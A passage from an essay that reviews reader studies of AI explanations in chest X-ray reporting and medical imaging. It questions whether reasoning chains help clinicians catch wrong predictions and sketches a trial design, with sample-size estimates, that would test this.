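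For abnormal cases, the average time fell from about 5.5 minutes without help to 2.5 minutes with the full output. For normal cases, it hardly changed. But the radiologists always received the full output last, after they had already examined the X-ray twice. They also received a finished draft with it, but not with the list. Either difference could explain the time saved, even if the reasoning didn't help. A fairer comparison would use different cases in each condition and supply the same draft with and without the reasoning.

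On a scale from 1 to 5, the radiologists' ratings averaged about 4.5 for correct statements about key observations and 4.7 for the absence of speculation. Their confidence was about half a point higher with the reasoning than with the list. In one case the model identified a shifted windpipe that a radiologist had overlooked, and in another its reasoning supported a diagnosis of granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule), which was later confirmed. In these cases the model helped by correcting a radiologist's omission or making a vague report more specific, which is valuable, but neither case shows a radiologist catching the model's mistake.

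Myronenko and colleagues also conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists check for errors, but the evidence for this is weak. The radiologists noticed a tube that the model had invented, and said they would look again if the model disagreed with them. They also agreed that the model had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, but people misled by a model are usually unaware of it. Myronenko and colleagues don't report how many of the model's predictions were wrong or what share of those the radiologists rejected.

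Zhang and colleagues tested CheXOne, which learned from synthetic chains, with five residents (radiologists in training) and six attending radiologists, who supervise residents and sign their reports. For each task, each reader received 20 of 80 studies from MIMIC-CXR. Residents took an average of 179 seconds to write a report from scratch and 65 seconds to edit a CheXOne draft. Attendings took 68 seconds to edit a CheXOne draft and 61 seconds to edit a resident's draft, a difference that wasn't significant.

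The attendings also compared pairs of drafts without knowing the source of either. They preferred CheXOne's draft in 30% of cases and the resident's in 45%, and rated the two as equal in 25%. Zhang and colleagues describe CheXOne's drafts as comparable or better in 55% of cases. By the same count, the residents' drafts were comparable or better in 70%. When the attendings had a preference, they chose the resident's draft 60% of the time.

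Attendings evidently didn't accept the drafts blindly. They changed the content of 47% of CheXOne's drafts and 45% of the residents', sometimes because a draft had missed a finding or misjudged its severity. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how many errors remained after editing, so the share that the attendings caught is unknown. The residents' time savings are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a resident who edits a draft in 65 seconds may have checked the X-ray efficiently or may have checked it less.

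The readers in these tasks also worked with draft reports, not CheXOne's reasoning chains, so the study supports using AI drafts but can't show that the chains helped anyone. Radiologists rated the chains separately and mostly agreed that they were factual, but those ratings didn't measure whether readers made better decisions with them.

| Study | Participants | Compared with | Acceptance of wrong predictions measured? |
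|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, first experiment | 340 online workers | Answer alone | Yes |
| He and colleagues | 30 online participants per condition and dataset | Explanation alone | Yes |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and medical students | Answer alone | Yes |
| Myronenko and colleagues | 2 radiologists | No AI; list of findings | No; time, confidence and other ratings |
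| Zhang and colleagues | 11 radiologists | Reports and drafts by residents | No; time, edits, preference and ratings |

### Trust is a different outcome

Many other medical experiments measure whether explanations increase trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion. Higher trust is an improvement only when the predictions are correct. An explanation that made doctors trust every prediction more, including wrong ones, would do well in such a study but increase over-reliance.

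People may also trust an explanation because it matches what they already think. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians and an AI system each named the features of a skin lesion that supported their diagnosis. Where the diagnoses agreed, clinicians trusted the system more when its features overlapped with their own, but the association was very weak (rank correlation 0.087). A stronger association would be a concern for models that imitate experts, because a doctor and a model can share the same mistaken reason.

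Some studies can't measure over-reliance because they give people only correct advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians reviewed eight cases with advice that experts had verified as accurate, either with or without marks on the X-ray. The marks helped physicians who weren't specialists in the task. But the best policy in such a study is to accept all the advice, so an explanation that encourages blind acceptance will look helpful.

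Interviews in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* suggest that the explanations radiologists trust most may not be the best ones for catching errors. To stage a cancer, or describe how far it has spread, radiologists find the individual lesions and then classify the whole pattern. One type of explanation let them verify each lesion, so they could notice local errors, but it didn't expose errors in the classification. They most trusted a different type, which resembled clinical reasoning. Expert chains resemble clinical reasoning by design, so developers should expect radiologists to trust them and should measure separately whether that trust is deserved.

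### The trial that would settle it

None of the studies described above compares how users respond to explanations from models trained with and without expert chains. Kayser and colleagues come closest, since their text model learned from radiologists' reports, but they compared its explanations with heatmaps and with no explanation, not with those of a model trained differently. None of the studies tests users on photo geolocation either.

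The trial would start with two models trained on the same images, one on expert chains and the other on synthetic chains. Researchers would then select test images for which both models give the same answer, right or wrong. Otherwise, users might do better with one model because it makes fewer mistakes. One group of users would see only the answer, a second would also see the synthetic-chain model's explanation, and a third would see the answer with the expert-chain model's explanation. Selecting images this way removes any difference in accuracy between the models, so a second stage would have to use each model's own predictions on all images.

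A fourth group could receive an explanation that the expert-trained model wrote for a different image with the same answer. It would sound just as expert, but much of its evidence wouldn't be in the image the user sees. If users accepted wrong answers as often with these explanations as with the matching ones, they would be responding to the tone and not checking the evidence.

The researchers would record how often users reject wrong answers and right answers, what final answers they give and how long they take. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejected wrong answers from 40% to 50%, they would need about 385 judgements of wrong answers per group. Changes in the rejection of right answers matter just as much, but they are smaller and need more data. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200 judgements of right answers per group. If the model is right 90% of the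 time, that rise cancels the benefit of rejecting 18 more of every 100 wrong answers.

If 30% of the predictions were wrong, as in Kayser and colleagues' study, each group would therefore need about 3,150 judgements, or about 160 people judging 20 images each. The actual number would be higher, because judgements by the same person or about the same image tend to be alike. Kayser and colleagues collected 1,700 judgements per condition, and Myronenko and colleagues collected 20.

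Geolocation would be easier to start with, because the correct answers are known, mistakes harm nobody, and participants don't need medical training. Researchers could give participants an illustrated guide to poles, posts and road lines, and record how long they used it before accepting or rejecting an answer. For chest X-rays, the CheXthought project may already have some of the necessary models.
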